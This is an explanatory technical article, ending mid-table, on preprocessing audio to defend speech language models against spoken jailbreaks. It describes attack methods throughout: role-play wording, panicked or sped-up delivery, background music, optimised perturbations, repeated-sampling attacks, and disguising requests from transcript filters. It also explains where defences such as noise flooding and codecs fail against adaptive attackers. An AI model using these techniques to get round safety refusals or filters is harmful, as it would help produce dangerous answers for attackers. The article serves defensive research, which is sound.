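# Preprocessing audio to defend speech models against spoken jailbreaks

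## Speech models, spoken jailbreaks and where preprocessing sits

A speech language model, also called a large audio-language model (LALM), is a language model that takes spoken audio as input. Voice assistants, telephone agents and in-car controls can run on such models. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A spoken jailbreak is an audio input designed to make the model answer such a request anyway.

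Developers can defend a speech model by retraining it or by putting a second model in front of it as a guard. A preprocessing defence instead changes the audio before the model receives it, for example by adding noise, compressing the recording, or slowing down sped-up speech. Because this leaves the model unchanged, even a company that rents its model and cannot see inside it can easily try it. Whether it works depends on what the attacker did to the audio and whom the attacker meant to fool.

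### One question through two kinds of model

Suppose someone takes about five seconds to ask a voice assistant how urbanisation affects local water systems. The microphone turns the question into a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, the list has about 80,000 entries.

In a cascaded model, a speech recogniser transcribes the waveform, a text-only language model answers the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. Two surveys, *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) and *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024), make similar criticisms of this design, namely that every stage adds delay and that transcription errors carry through to the answer. The language model also never receives the speaker's tone of voice. Developers still build cascades, partly because the intermediate text is easy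 to inspect. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends a cascade to anyone who wants to run policy checks on the transcript before the language model responds.

An end-to-end model doesn't use a transcript. Software first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The model in *OmniVinci* (2025) uses 128 bands and measures them over 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. Thirty seconds of audio gives 3,000 of these frames, which an encoder, a neural network that condenses the sound, reduces to 750 vectors. The five-second question would become 500 frames and then 125 vectors. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), where the encoder also produces 25 vectors a second, a small extra network called an adapter converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words.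 The language model then processes the vectors together with any text instructions.

Some end-to-end models use discrete codes in place of these continuous vectors. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one with a neural codec, a learned compressor, as its front end. The codec replaces every 600 samples of 24 kHz audio with one entry from a list of 4,096, so the question about water systems becomes 200 codes. Codes are convenient because the language model can treat them like text, but they lose detail. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how training began with codes but switched to continuous features for the later stages, because the codes made it harder for the model to pick up fine acoustic detail.

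A preprocessing defence acts after the audio arrives and before the recogniser or encoder takes it in. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of spoken jailbreaks and defences, shows it as an optional block between the incoming audio and the model. In practice, some processing usually happens there already. Google's Gemini models downsample incoming audio and merge several channels into one, according to Google's *Audio understanding*, and *Apertus 1.5* sets every input to the same peak level. OpenAI's *Server events* documents an optional noise filter that acts before the audio reaches the model. OpenAI offers the filter to improve accuracy, and its documentation does not present it as a security measure, but an attacker's signal still has to survive it.

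End-to-end models can behave much like cascades. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared end-to-end models with cascades built on the same underlying language model, so any difference had to come from how they handled audio. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade. The two agreed at 0.93 when sorting news stories by topic (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript in the models' intermediate layers, and erasing that information damaged their performance. Qwen2-Audio, another open model, differed much more from its cascade, with agreement of 0.54 on judging sentiment. These tests used ordinary tasks and models that are no longer new, and they did not measure refusals. The results suggest that the label "end-to-end" is a poor guide to how much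 a model depends on sound beyond the words, and that a defence that preserves little besides the words would harm the performance of some models more than others.

### What the attacker changes

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts published attacks by the layer at which they intervene. Whether preprocessing can help against each class depends on whether the attack leaves anything in the signal that a filter could remove.

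Some attackers change only the words, wrapping the request in role-play or fiction or hiding it among harmless questions. The audio is clean speech, so preprocessing has nothing to remove. A defence against these attacks has to consider what the words mean.

Other attacks keep the request and change the speaker's accent, emotion, age or speaking style. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) isolated this effect by having a synthetic voice speak the same transcripts in a neutral, panicked, angry, whispered or fast delivery. On Qwen2-Audio, the panicked version drew harmful answers to 38 of 95 requests, against 4 for the neutral one. Panic is spread over the pitch, loudness and timing of the speech rather than carried by a separate signal, so preprocessing could not remove it and leave the rest of the speech unchanged. A defence could instead flatten the delivery, or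 discard the voice and keep the words.

The third class consists of ordinary edits to the signal, such as changing the speed or pitch, or adding reverberation or background music. Attackers do not compute these edits for a particular model. The edits leave a trace, and a defender who recognises one may be able to reverse it, by slowing the speech down again or separating the voice from the music. This class overlaps with the voice class, since fast speech can come from either the speaker or software.

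Most preprocessing defences were first proposed to counter optimised perturbations. The attacker computes a signal against a model, usually a faint one, that changes the model's answer when added to the audio. The signal is foreign to the speech and often depends on fine detail, so disturbing that detail may stop the attack. The class has since grown to include attacks, described by Feng and colleagues, that append a separate segment of sound, pass as natural background noise, or search over a model's discrete codes and synthesise a recording from the result. A recording synthesised this way has no clean original for a defence to recover.

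Attackers can combine classes of attack, and they can also keep trying. A repeated-sampling attack, or Best-of-N, sends randomly edited versions of one request until one succeeds. Feng and colleagues ran it both with changes of voice and with ordinary edits, allowing 20 versions of each request. To stop the attack, a defence has to block all 20.

### Whom the disguise is for

Speeding up a spoken request or adding background music can make the model answer when it would have refused the same request in plain speech. It can also hide the request from a person in the room, or from a filter that checks a transcript and blocks what looks harmful.

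In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who plays a sound after a legitimate user has finished speaking but is still present. An optimised perturbation in the sound jailbreaks the model. To hide the attack, the attacker may also speed up the spoken part so that the user does not understand it and a speech recogniser cannot transcribe it correctly. By contrast, in the work that Feng and colleagues survey, ordinary audio edits affected whether the model refused, with no bystander or filter to deceive.

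A transcript filter is easier to get past than one might expect, because an end-to-end model never uses the transcript that the filter checks. OpenAI warns developers in its reference for voice sessions that the models take audio directly and a separate recogniser writes the transcript. The transcript may differ from the model's interpretation, so OpenAI says it should be treated only as a rough guide.

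The same preprocessing step can therefore succeed at one job and fail at the other. Slowing sped-up speech back down may let the filter read and block a request without changing how the model itself behaves. If the speed-up weakened the model's refusal, slowing the speech may restore it, but only to the level the model shows on plain speech. Across the ten open models that Feng and colleagues tested, 7% of plainly spoken harmful requests still drew harmful answers. A developer could also clean a copy of the audio for the filter and give the model the original. Ordinary users would then lose no sound quality, but the model would still receive whatever the attacker had put in the audio. An experiment that reports only whether the whole system blocked a request does not distinguish these cases.

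### The families of preprocessing

Many of the methods come from earlier work on plain speech recognition. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, credits one group with trying added perturbation, compression, quantisation, smoothing, reconstruction and downsampling on recognisers, well before the same ideas reached speech language models. The main families now are these:

- Noise flooding adds random noise to the input in the hope of disrupting an optimised perturbation.
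- Filtering and smoothing cut away some frequencies or average neighbouring samples; downsampling and quantisation, which rounds samples to fewer levels, also discard fine detail.
- MP3 and AAC compression throw out detail that human listeners are unlikely to notice.
- Neural codecs turn the audio into discrete codes and back, so that only what the codes can express comes through.
- Denoising and purification rebuild the speech with a denoiser or a generative model, as AudioPure does with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean signals from noisy ones.
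- Speed normalisation estimates how fast the speech is and brings it to a usual pace.
- Music removal separates the voice from the accompaniment and passes on the voice.
- Transcription and resynthesis turn the speech into text and have a standard synthetic voice read it out.

Speed normalisation and music removal address ordinary edits, while the first five families mostly address optimised perturbations. Transcription and resynthesis removes the most, since it discards the original voice and everything else in the recording except the words. In effect, it puts the front half of a cascade before an end-to-end model. The words still reach the model, including any role-play. Feng and colleagues' input interventions also include some defences that add a computed signal to trigger the model's refusal instead of cleaning the audio.

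### Attackers and measures

How impressive a result is depends a good deal on the attacker in the experiment. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this. A black-box attacker sees only the model's replies. Qian and Li's attacker, for instance, sends six fixed versions of each request and sees only the replies to them. A transfer attack falls between the two, because the attacker computes a perturbation on a model they can read and then plays it to a different model that they have only black-box access to.

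An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence in place. This knowledge is separate from access to the model, and for preprocessing it may matter more. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which concerns attacks that keep a model talking without end, reports that lossy compression can weaken optimised perturbations but cautions that an attacker may account for the preprocessing when computing them. Repeated sampling is a cruder form of adaptation that requires no knowledge of the defence. If every attempt passes through the defence, any that succeed have already survived it.

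The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Studies calculate it differently. Peri and colleagues exclude requests that the model already answered unsafely before any attack, while Feng and colleagues count all 100 of theirs. The number of tries per request matters even more. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty tries would succeed for 64% of requests (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real tries on the same request are not independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but a rate for a single recording is still not comparable to a rate for the best of twenty.

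A model that cannot make out a question will not give a harmful answer to it. When asked about laundering money, one of the models that Peri and colleagues tested replied with advice about lending it. They sensibly count an attack as successful only if the answer is both unsafe and relevant, but this means a preprocessing defence can also lower the attack success rate just by making speech unintelligible.

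Two other measures help to detect this. Word error rate is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word question give 20%. Qian and Li used it to check their recordings and dropped three of their 100 requests because the word error rate was 5% or more. Benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. It needs a baseline, because models in Feng and colleagues' tests refused 17% of harmless requests even without a defence. A low benign refusal rate does not show that users are well served, because it doesn't count harmless questions that get a useless answer.

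Loudness comparisons use decibels. Write x for a sample of the original speech and d for what the attacker added to that sample. The signal-to-perturbation ratio is then

SPR = 10 × log₁₀ ( Σx² / Σd² )

with both sums running over the whole recording. Signal-to-noise ratio has the same formula, with the noise in place of the perturbation. In both, a higher number means a quieter addition, and at 0 dB the addition carries as much power as the speech.

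At 60 dB the logarithm is 6, so the speech has 10⁶ times the power of the perturbation. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the speech has 1,000 times the amplitude. If the speech in a digital recording typically swings by 3,000 steps, the perturbation swings by about 3. Peri and colleagues' white-box perturbations were even fainter, averaging 62 to 68 dB. They also tried noise flooding as a defence at several levels, including 30 dB, where the noise has about one thirty-second of the amplitude of the speech and about 32 times the amplitude of a perturbation at 60 dB.

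## What signal theory says a transformation can and cannot remove

Without a defence, a speech language model f that receives audio x outputs f(x). The defender controls only the preprocessing, g, which changes the output to f(g(x)). *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) uses this notation for a speech recogniser behind a neural codec, and *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes AudioPure in much the same form.

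A useful transformation g must turn the disguised and plain versions of a request into nearly the same audio, so that g(T(x)) is close to g(x), where T is the attacker's edit. It must also preserve whatever harmless requests need. It could easily meet the first requirement alone by replacing every recording with silence, or the second alone by changing nothing. Meeting both is hard because the defender doesn't know in advance which recordings are disguised, so g has to apply the same rule to every recording.

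*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) plotted the encoder's output for recordings with different edits and found that they clustered mainly by type of edit, not by what the speaker said. The model's encoder therefore doesn't merge plain and disguised versions of the same speech, and the later layers receive a different representation of each. The clustering appeared both in SALMONN-7B, which the edits jailbroke easily, and in Qwen2-Audio-7B, which resisted them well, so it can't by itself explain why a model is vulnerable.

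Even a perfect merge only exposes the request, and the model still has to refuse it. In Feng and colleagues' tests, repeated sampling with ordinary edits succeeded on 22% of requests. A g that undid every edit would have cut that only to about 7%, the rate for plain speech. It could also do worse, because a model may refuse less reliably on g(x) than on x simply because processed speech is less familiar to it. The edits in those tests included added noise and codec conversion, which defenders also use.

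### Undoing a change of speed

The limits on reversing speed changes and removing music follow from arithmetic and general facts about sound, not from measurements on speech language models.

Speeding up a recording by resampling shortens it and raises every frequency by the same factor. At three times the speed, a 1,000 Hz tone becomes a 3,000 Hz tone. A defender who knows the factor can slow the recording by the same amount to restore its original pace and pitch, but not necessarily all of the original sound. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second can only represent frequencies up to half that rate, or 8,000 Hz. A threefold speed-up therefore permanently removes any original content above 8,000 ÷ 3, or about 2,700 Hz. Telephone speech traditionally reaches about 3,400 Hz, so the slowed recording would sound duller than a phone call. Much of the energy in "s" and "f" is at even higher frequencies,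 so "sin" and "fin" would be hard to tell apart.

A file sampled 48,000 times a second can hold frequencies up to 24,000 Hz, so a recording sped up threefold keeps its original content up to 8,000 Hz. The defender can recover all of that content only by slowing the file down before any other software reduces its sampling rate.

Other software cuts the waveform into short overlapping pieces and drops some of them, which speeds up speech without raising its pitch. This preserves high frequencies but may lose brief sounds. The burst that helps a listener tell "t" from "k" lasts perhaps one or two hundredths of a second, and if it falls in a dropped piece, slowing the recording cannot restore it. The defender also needs to know which method the attacker used, because resampling a recording whose pitch never changed would correct the pace but make the voice far too deep.

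The defender usually doesn't know how much the audio was sped up and has to estimate the factor from the speaking rate. If software counts 12 syllables a second, the factor is 3 for a speaker who normally says 4 a second, but 2 for one who normally says 6. Pitch can help if the edit raised it, but a deep voice at 100 Hz sped up by a factor of 3 comes out at 300 Hz, which is also a plausible pitch for a child.

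A transformation g can merge the plain and sped-up versions of a recording without using the true speed-up factor. If g brings every recording to 4 syllables a second, both versions end up at the same pace, whoever is speaking. This also slows down honest people who talk fast, which seems tolerable. However, g has to count syllables in the disguised recording, and background music or reverberation could make that count wrong.

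In an end-to-end model, a threefold speed-up would reduce the question about water systems from 125 vectors to about 42 by the time it reaches the language model. Slowing the audio back down also restores the number of vectors, but the encoder computes them from a recording that contains less information than the original.

Other edits in Feng and colleagues' test vary in how fully a defender can reverse them. Trimming removes added silence almost completely. Reverberation overlays the speech with many delayed copies of itself, so removing it requires estimating the echoes from the recording. Later processing can estimate what a lossy codec discarded but cannot recover it.

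### Separating a voice from music

Each sample of a recording with background music is the sum of a voice value and a music value. For a five-second question sampled at 16 kHz, the defender has 80,000 known sums and 160,000 unknown values. Any guess at the voice fits the recording exactly, because whatever remains can count as music. A separator therefore needs a learned prior, a model of what voices and music usually sound like, to choose among the possible answers.

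Voice and music are easier to separate in some cases. A smart speaker playing the music already has the signal to subtract, though not the room's effect on it. Stereo provides a second mixture of the two at each moment, which helps when the voice and the music come from different directions. This advantage is lost if a service merges the channels first, as Google's does.

Many separators try to isolate the voice by multiplying each cell of the spectrogram by a number between 0 and 1. This scales the voice and music in a cell equally, so a voice with ten times the music's power still has ten times its power afterwards. Such a separator improves the recording only by turning down the cells that music dominates, along with any speech in them. It leaves some music under the voice and some gaps in the voice. Separators that generate the voice afresh avoid this limit, but they can generate sounds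 the speaker never made. Music with singing is even harder to remove, because knowing what voices sound like is not enough to identify the one making the request.

The effect of any music left after preprocessing depends on why the music helped the jailbreak. Faint traces may do little harm if the model refused less because speech over music was unfamiliar. But if the attacker hid an optimised perturbation in the music, the traces might preserve part of it.

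### Why compression discards faint detail

MP3 and AAC encoders convert short stretches of sound into frequency components and round each component to a multiple of a step size. They choose the step sizes using a model of hearing. A loud sound masks quieter sounds close to it in frequency and time, so the encoder can use larger steps there without a listener noticing.

Rounding removes a small perturbation from some components of a signal and enlarges it in others. Suppose a defense rounds each component to the nearest multiple of 20 and the attacker adds 3 to each one. A speech value of 4 becomes 7, and both round to 0, so the perturbation vanishes. It also vanishes at 126, because 126 and 129 both round to 120. But 128 rounds to 120 and 131 rounds to 140, so the change grows from 3 to 20. If the values are spread evenly between steps, this happens to 3 in every 20 components, and the average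 change is still 3.

Rounding completely removes a faint perturbation only where there is almost no speech. Elsewhere, it cancels most of the perturbation's small changes and enlarges a few. This could well break an attack that depends on an exact pattern, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who knows the rounding steps and can choose which values to push across a boundary.

Some attackers use a model of hearing too. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, describe an attack on recognisers that keeps the perturbation below the threshold at which people would hear it. An MP3 encoder rounds most coarsely in roughly the places where people wouldn't hear a change, so hiding the perturbation from listeners should make it easier for compression to disrupt. An attacker who doesn't mind being heard can put the perturbation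 elsewhere.

Neural codecs round as well, but to entries in learned lists called codebooks. The codec's encoder turns a short stretch of sound into a vector r₁. The codec finds the nearest entry q₁ in the first codebook, subtracts it, and looks up the remainder in the next codebook. Prescott and colleagues write this residual quantisation as

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

where qₖ is the entry in codebook k nearest to rₖ. After N codebooks, a decoder rebuilds the sound from q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N. The number N is the depth.

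Suppose each vector is a single number, the first codebook contains tens, the second units and the third tenths. If the plain sound is 73.6 and the perturbed sound is 73.9, both become 70 with one codebook and 74 with two. With three, they remain 73.6 and 73.9. A codec with one or two codebooks therefore removes the perturbation, while a codec with three reproduces it along with the speech. But the codec treats a difference of 0.3 the same way whether it comes from an attacker or from the speaker's pronunciation, so using fewer codebooks also removes detail from the speech.

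Prescott and colleagues used two neural codecs, EnCodec and DAC, with six codebooks at 750 bits a second each, or 4,500 in total. Uncompressed 16-bit audio at 24 kHz takes 384,000 bits a second, so the codecs have to discard much of the signal. When attacks on speech recognisers did not account for the codec, an intermediate number of codebooks worked best, but that advantage largely disappeared once the attacks accounted for the quantisation.

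When an attack fails against a transformation g that rounds, such as a codec, it is hard to tell why. A small change to the input usually leaves the rounded output the same, so an attacker who follows gradients can't tell which way to move. The attack may have failed because g removed the perturbation or because the attacker's search got stuck. The defender should expect the protection to last only in the first case.

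### What added noise can guarantee

Peri and colleagues argue that noise flooding works because a speech encoder tolerates random noise that can drown out the perturbation. They call it a simplified version of randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee for the full method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and their proof shows what the simplification gives up.

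Suppose for now that f gives one of two verdicts, "refuse" or "answer". Randomised smoothing makes many copies of x, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample of each copy, and returns the verdict that f gives most often. Let p be the probability that f refuses a noisy copy, with p above one half. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, whose size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. The theorem is that the majority verdict remains "refuse" for every perturbation with

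‖δ‖ < R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the threshold, in standard deviations from the mean, that a normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33.

The proof considers the worst f consistent with what the defender knows. Before the attack, the noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, and f refuses a share p of them. The perturbation moves the centre by δ. To minimise refusals after the move, the worst f refuses points where the moved cloud is least dense relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, this relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore refuses every point short of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and answers every point beyond it.

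For the original cloud to have a share p on the near side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖ reduces the refusal probability to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because for the worst f the verdict changes just beyond this one.

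The theorem holds regardless of how f works, so it applies to neural networks. But it guarantees only that the verdict stays the same. If f mostly answers a harmful request under noise, smoothing makes that answer stable too.

If one second of speech sampled at 16 kHz has root-mean-square amplitude A and the noise is 30 dB lower, then σ = A/31.6. With p = 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ, or about 0.074A. The speech has 16,000 samples, so its Euclidean norm is √16,000 × A, or about 126A, which is roughly 1,700 times the radius. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations at least about 65 dB below the speech. The noise is much larger than any perturbation it protects against because it is spread over 16,000 independent directions, while an attacker can concentrate a perturbation in one.

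Peri and colleagues' white-box perturbations, at 62 to 68 dB, were close to this limit. Longer speech makes the limit stricter. Five seconds of speech has five times the energy of one second at the same loudness, but the radius doesn't grow, so the perturbation must be about 72 dB below the speech. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger radius. A longer question doesn't gain this advantage if the extra seconds contain new words instead of repeating the old ones.

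Louder noise extends the guarantee as long as p stays high. Making the noise 10 dB louder would lower the limit for one second from 65 to 55 dB. Whether p stays high depends on how well the model handles the noise. For DeepSpeech2, an older recogniser that Olivier and Raj tested, word error rate rose from 9.7% on clean speech to 27% with σ at 0.01 of full scale and 63% at 0.02. Newer models do better. Prescott and colleagues measured 6.1% for Whisper under random noise with a standard deviation just above 0.01, against 5.3% without it. They had raised every recording to full volume first, so the comparison with DeepSpeech2 is rough.

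A defender can also denoise the audio after adding the noise. The theorem allows any f, so f can be a denoiser followed by the model, and the guarantee still holds. Olivier and Raj cut DeepSpeech2's 63% to 33% with a standard speech-enhancement filter. AudioPure also works this way, and Wu and colleagues report that its certified accuracy in recognising short spoken commands is more than 5% higher than that of the methods they compared it with.

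The theorem doesn't protect against ordinary edits, because its guarantee depends on sample-by-sample differences. Half a second of silence before a question makes no difference to a listener, but it shifts every later sample. The shifted and original recordings are then nearly unrelated at any given sample, so their difference has about twice the power of the speech, which gives a signal-to-perturbation ratio of −3 dB. Adding music as loud as the voice gives a ratio of 0 dB. Both ratios are far below 65 dB, where the guarantee begins.

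### Why one noisy pass guarantees nothing

Noise flooding sends one noisy copy to the model and returns its answer, but the theorem concerns the majority verdict across noisy copies, and a single copy can land in the minority. If the model refuses a noisy copy with probability p = 0.99, it still answers one copy in a hundred without any perturbation. A perturbation at the edge of the radius can lower the chance of refusal to one half.

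One copy is not enough to estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy draws a refusal. If n copies all draw refusals, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For one copy, that bound is only 0.001. Certifying a radius requires a bound above 0.5, which takes ten unanimous copies, and a bound of 0.99 takes 688. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ requires about 100,000 copies, even if every one gets the same verdict. A defender who only wants the majority verdict needs far fewer.

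Voting helps even with a handful of copies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence for text models that randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbroken. If each copy independently has an 80% chance of a safe answer, the majority of eleven is safe about 99% of the time. SmoothLLM's certificate also assumes that the attack stops working once enough of its characters change. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) reports that in text, too, heavy noise often destroys the meaning of a prompt before the certified radius becomes useful.

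A more basic obstacle is that a speech language model produces sentences, and sentences that differ by even one word belong to different classes. When Olivier and Raj ran a recogniser on 100 noisy copies of a recording, they typically got 100 different transcripts, so there was no majority. They voted on each word separately instead, which improved accuracy, but the theorem doesn't cover word-by-word voting.

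In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) call treating each sentence as a class "essentially useless" and add a second model as a judge, which labels each answer harmful or harmless. The theorem then applies to the label, but the smoothed system returns only that label, so something else has to choose an answer to show the user. If the judge has error rate e and labels a share q of answers harmless, they calculate the true harmless share as (q − e)/(1 − 2e). They also show that a defender who doesn't know e can safely use q as the estimate if q is above one half and e is below one half.

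That reassurance holds only if the judge passes harmful answers at the same rate as it rejects harmless ones. Suppose 40% of the answers are harmless and the judge passes all of them, along with a third of the harmful ones. It then labels 60% of all answers harmless, and the defender certifies the system even though most of its answers are harmful. This gap seems serious because an attacker may well find harmful answers that the judge tends to miss.

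The running time may be manageable. With a vision-language model on four data-centre GPUs, Seferis and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds for 100 noisy images and 38 seconds for 1,000, and 100 images gave about 60% of the radius that 1,000 did. They tested only image perturbations, so their results can't be used to predict the radius or running time for speech.

### When the attacker can try again

Smoothing asks whether one recording can change the verdict, but a repeated-sampling attacker sends many. The earlier sum for twenty tries is one case of a general formula. If each try succeeds independently with probability p (from here on the attacker's chance, not the defender's), the chance of at least one success in N tries is

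1 − (1 − p)^N

For example, if each try succeeds with probability p = 0.02, an attacker who makes N = 20 independent tries has a 33% chance of at least one success. A defence that halves p to 0.01 reduces this chance to 18%, but it rises to 87% if the attacker makes 200 tries. When p is small, the chance depends almost entirely on p × N, so doubling the number of tries cancels out a halved success rate.

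The formula can greatly overestimate success because real tries are not independent. If each of 20 tries had the 7% success rate of plain speech, the formula would predict success on 77% of requests, but Feng and colleagues measured 22%. The edits may have had different success rates from plain speech, but most of the gap more likely comes from differences between requests and between models. If half the requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 2%, but 20 tries succeed on only 28% of requests, and more tries can never raise that above 50%.

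A g that merges versions reduces N instead of p. If 20 edited recordings all become the same audio, the attacker has in effect made one try, apart from any randomness in how the model words its answer. If they become four distinct recordings, the 33% in the illustration falls to 8%. This is a reason to prefer a deterministic g, such as speed normalisation, against this kind of attacker. By contrast, noise flooding with fresh noise turns even an identical recording into a new try each time the attacker sends it. Merging doesn't stop an attacker who rewords the request, because that is a new try under any g that preserves the words.

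## Experiments on noise optimised to break a model

The guarantee from randomised smoothing covers only very faint perturbations and needs many noisy copies of each recording. In experiments, adding noise once has often stopped much louder perturbations. The earliest experiments used speech recognisers and speaker verification systems, which check whether speakers are who they claim to be.

### Early defences for recognisers

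By 2019, researchers had tried defending against perturbed speech with compression, quantisation, filtering and smoothing. Peri and colleagues trace noise flooding partly to a 2018 study that used noise to detect perturbed recordings rather than to clean them.

Temporal-consistency checks also detect attacks. They transcribe the first half of a recording separately and compare the result with the first half of the full transcript. In unaltered speech the two nearly match, because the opening words don't depend on what comes later. A perturbation computed to produce a particular sentence from the whole recording often produces something else from half of it. The check suits speech recognisers because they produce transcripts to compare, but a speech language model may answer half a question quite differently from the whole question even when there is no attack.

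Wu and colleagues tested five of the simple transformations on a classifier of spoken digits: average smoothing, median smoothing, downsampling, and two frequency filters. All five left accuracy on clean speech at 99% or 100%. A white-box attacker who knew about the defence and had enough time to search reduced accuracy to 1% or less, the same as with no defence. A black-box attacker, who could only query the system, reduced accuracy to between 16% and 24% with a transformation and to 21% without one, so the transformations made almost no difference.

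### Adding noise and taking it out again

AudioPure, which Wu and colleagues built to do better, first mixes a little noise into the recording:

x_noisy = √ᾱ × x + √(1 − ᾱ) × z

Here x is the recording, z is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ is a number slightly below 1 that falls with each step of noise. If ᾱ is 0.9999, the speech keeps 99.995% of its amplitude and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1% of full scale.

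A diffusion model then works backwards, estimating the noise in the recording at each step and subtracting part of it, until it reaches an estimate of the clean speech. The model learned to do this from ordinary speech with artificial noise added, so it tends to restore the usual features of speech and not the attacker's perturbation. The result goes to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

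The right amount of noise depends on the size of the perturbation. For the faintest perturbations Wu and colleagues tried, accuracy fell from 94% with one step of noise to 67% with ten, because the extra noise also covered up the speech. When they allowed perturbations eight times larger, accuracy was 0% with one step and 69% with five. A defender has to choose the number of steps before knowing how large the perturbation will be.

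With three steps, AudioPure kept accuracy at 84% under the longest attacks, compared with 65% to 71% for adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on attacked recordings. Its accuracy on clean speech was 97%. Purifying the spectrogram instead of the waveform was less effective, with 49% accuracy under one of the two kinds of attack. The authors suggest this is because a spectrogram has already discarded information.

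AudioPure's denoising step contributes little to the protection, at least in speaker verification. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, ran AudioPure with and without that step and measured the equal error rate. Requiring a closer match makes a verifier admit fewer impostors but reject more genuine speakers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of impostors admitted equals the share of genuine speakers rejected, and guessing gives 50%.

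Without a defence, the verifier's equal error rate was 1.25% on genuine recordings and 69.35% under attack. Full AudioPure, with one step, reduced the error rate under attack to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it reduced it to 4.05%. For a five-second recording, the full method took about 0.4 seconds on the test hardware, and adding the noise alone took about 0.035 seconds.

Results from a rival purifier, DAP, support the same conclusion. DAP runs the denoising steps directly on the attacked recording without adding noise first, and its average error rates were 13% to 19%, compared with about 3.5% for AudioPure. DAP also differs in its training and design, so the missing noise may not explain the whole gap. In all of these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation against the verifier alone, without accounting for the purifier.

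Bai and colleagues concluded that a defender should choose the noise better instead of removing it. They trained a network to predict noise suited to each recording and mixed its prediction with random noise. The verifier stayed fixed during training, and the network learned to add noise that let the verifier match both genuine and attacked recordings to the original speaker. The equal error rate on genuine recordings was 1.75%, against 2.90% with AudioPure, and processing five seconds of speech took about 0.07 seconds. A two-step version cut the success rate of a query-based black-box attack from 76.6% to 2.4%. One neural codec in the comparison did equally well against that attack without training on attacked speech.

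### Why free text may be harder to protect

The digit classifier chooses among ten words, and a verifier accepts or rejects a speaker. A defence for either succeeds if it restores the correct choice, but a speech language model must still refuse the request after a defence recovers it. AudioPure's diffusion model also had an easy task, since it only had to model the sound of ten short words. A purifier for a voice assistant has to preserve any word in any sentence, and one damaged word can change the meaning of a long question. Speaker verification tolerates noise because evidence about a voice builds up over the whole recording and the verifier doesn't need to recognise the words.

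The attacker's task also changes. Many different answers count as harmful, which gives the attacker more ways to succeed, but the answer has to stay coherent and relevant for several sentences. Peri and colleagues designed their attack to make the model begin by agreeing, because a model that starts to comply tends to continue. In some of their examples, however, the model began with a refusal and then supplied harmful content anyway. AudioPure's 84% accuracy therefore doesn't predict how many jailbreaks it would stop.

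### Noise flooding on speech language models

Peri and colleagues tested noise directly on speech language models. They began with 390 harmful written questions and kept the 180 that two leading text models both refused. Fifteen people read these aloud, and recordings at two sampling rates gave 360 clips. The team built four models, all small by current standards, around one audio encoder. Two used Flan-T5 as the language model and two used Mistral-7B. Before any attack, the models gave safe and relevant answers to between 81% and 98% of the clips.

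The attacker had white-box access and computed a separate perturbation for each clip and each model. Claude 2.1, a text model, judged the answers, and the search stopped at the first answer judged both unsafe and relevant. The team then added white noise at four levels to the attacked clips. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for each model. "Pre-trained" models were first trained to transcribe speech, and S-Mistral-FT had extra safety training on text.

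| Model | No defence | Noise at 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| S-FlanT5, pre-trained | 90.9 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| S-Mistral, pre-trained | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
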